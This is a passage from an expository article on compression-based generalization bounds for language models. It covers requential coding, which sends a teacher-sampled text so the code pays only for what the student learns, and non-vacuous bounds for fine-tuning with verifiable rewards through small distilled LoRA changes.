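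This argument has two problems. The crossover is an extrapolation, and the exponent of ½ has an uncertainty of 0.1. More importantly, subtracting the final loss doesn't produce a file from which anyone could rebuild the model. Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026), in *Requential Coding*, call the estimate non-rigorous for this reason. A bound that uses this estimate shows how the gap might behave but doesn't guarantee it.

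### Paying only for what the model learns

In July 2026, Qiu and colleagues replaced the estimate with a real code. The sequential code has to transmit the exact training text, most of which is unpredictable detail that the model never learns. Their method sends a substitute text that is much cheaper to describe. It uses two models: a teacher, which trains on real data, and a student, which is the model to be compressed. At each step:

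1. The student generates a long list of candidate batches of text, using a random seed that the sender and receiver share.
2. The sender picks one candidate by a rule that makes it a random sample from the teacher's distribution.
3. The sender transmits the position of that candidate in the list.
4. Both sides train their copies of the student on it.

The receiver does not need the teacher. Sending the position takes about KL(teacher‖student) bits plus a small overhead, so the code length is close to zero when the two models agree. Suppose a batch has one million tokens, the text takes four bits per token to encode, and KL(teacher‖student) is 0.01 bits per token. The sequential code uses four million bits for the batch, and the new one uses about 10,000.

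Sending such a message could be infeasible, because the sender may have to examine around 2^10,000 candidates. Qiu and colleagues therefore calculate the message's length without sending it, by training the student on samples taken directly from the teacher. A bound requires only that a short code exists, and they show that the actual length would stay close to the calculated one.

For models trained with the best ratio of text to weights, the code took about one bit per weight. This is well below the 3.6 bits per weight of random data that Morris and colleagues' models could memorise. In Finzi and colleagues' formula, going from four bits per weight to one would reduce the two largest terms from 2.0 nats to 0.6.

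Qiu and colleagues report the tightest bounds so far for language models with a billion weights trained in this way. The bounds are tighter than those from four-bit rounding, even assuming that rounding doesn't harm the model, and they tighten further as the models grow. At the same loss, larger models also had shorter codes than smaller ones, the opposite of the result in the 2022 image experiments. The guarantee applies to the student, which is still a good model because its loss on real text stays close to the teacher's.

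### Fine-tuning with very few bits

Code length also gives bounds for later stages of training. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a language model answers questions, a program checks the answers, and training makes the correct ones more likely. In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) calculated what they describe as the first non-vacuous bounds for this method.

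One difficulty is that the model chooses its tokens at random, with probabilities that depend on its weights. Zhu and colleagues separate out the randomness by drawing noise in advance, adding it to the scores of the possible tokens, and taking the token with the highest total. If the noise follows a Gumbel distribution, each token is chosen with the same probability as before. The answer is then a fixed function of the question, the noise and the weights, so the union bound over codes applies.

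The file contains only the change from the pretrained model. With 10,000 questions, many sampled answers to each, and 95% confidence, the guaranteed accuracy is about 6 percentage points below the measured accuracy for a 100-bit change and about 19 points below for a 1,000-bit change. To keep the change small, Zhu and colleagues first used LoRA to train a teacher with many adjustable parameters. They then trained a student with far fewer, in some cases only one, to imitate the teacher, and rounded the result. The larger teacher does not loosen the bound, because the bound depends on the final model and not on how it was found.

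The students kept 84–97% of the teachers' performance, and their files were on average about 15,000 times smaller. Across mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries, the guaranteed accuracy was 9–51% above that of the pretrained model and within 6–11% of the fine-tuned model's measured accuracy.

These bounds are much tighter than those for pretraining because the prior includes the pretrained model. They limit overfitting during fine-tuning but don't account for what the model learned in pretraining. They also require the pretrained model to be independent of the fine-tuning questions, which it wouldn't be if its pretraining data included them.
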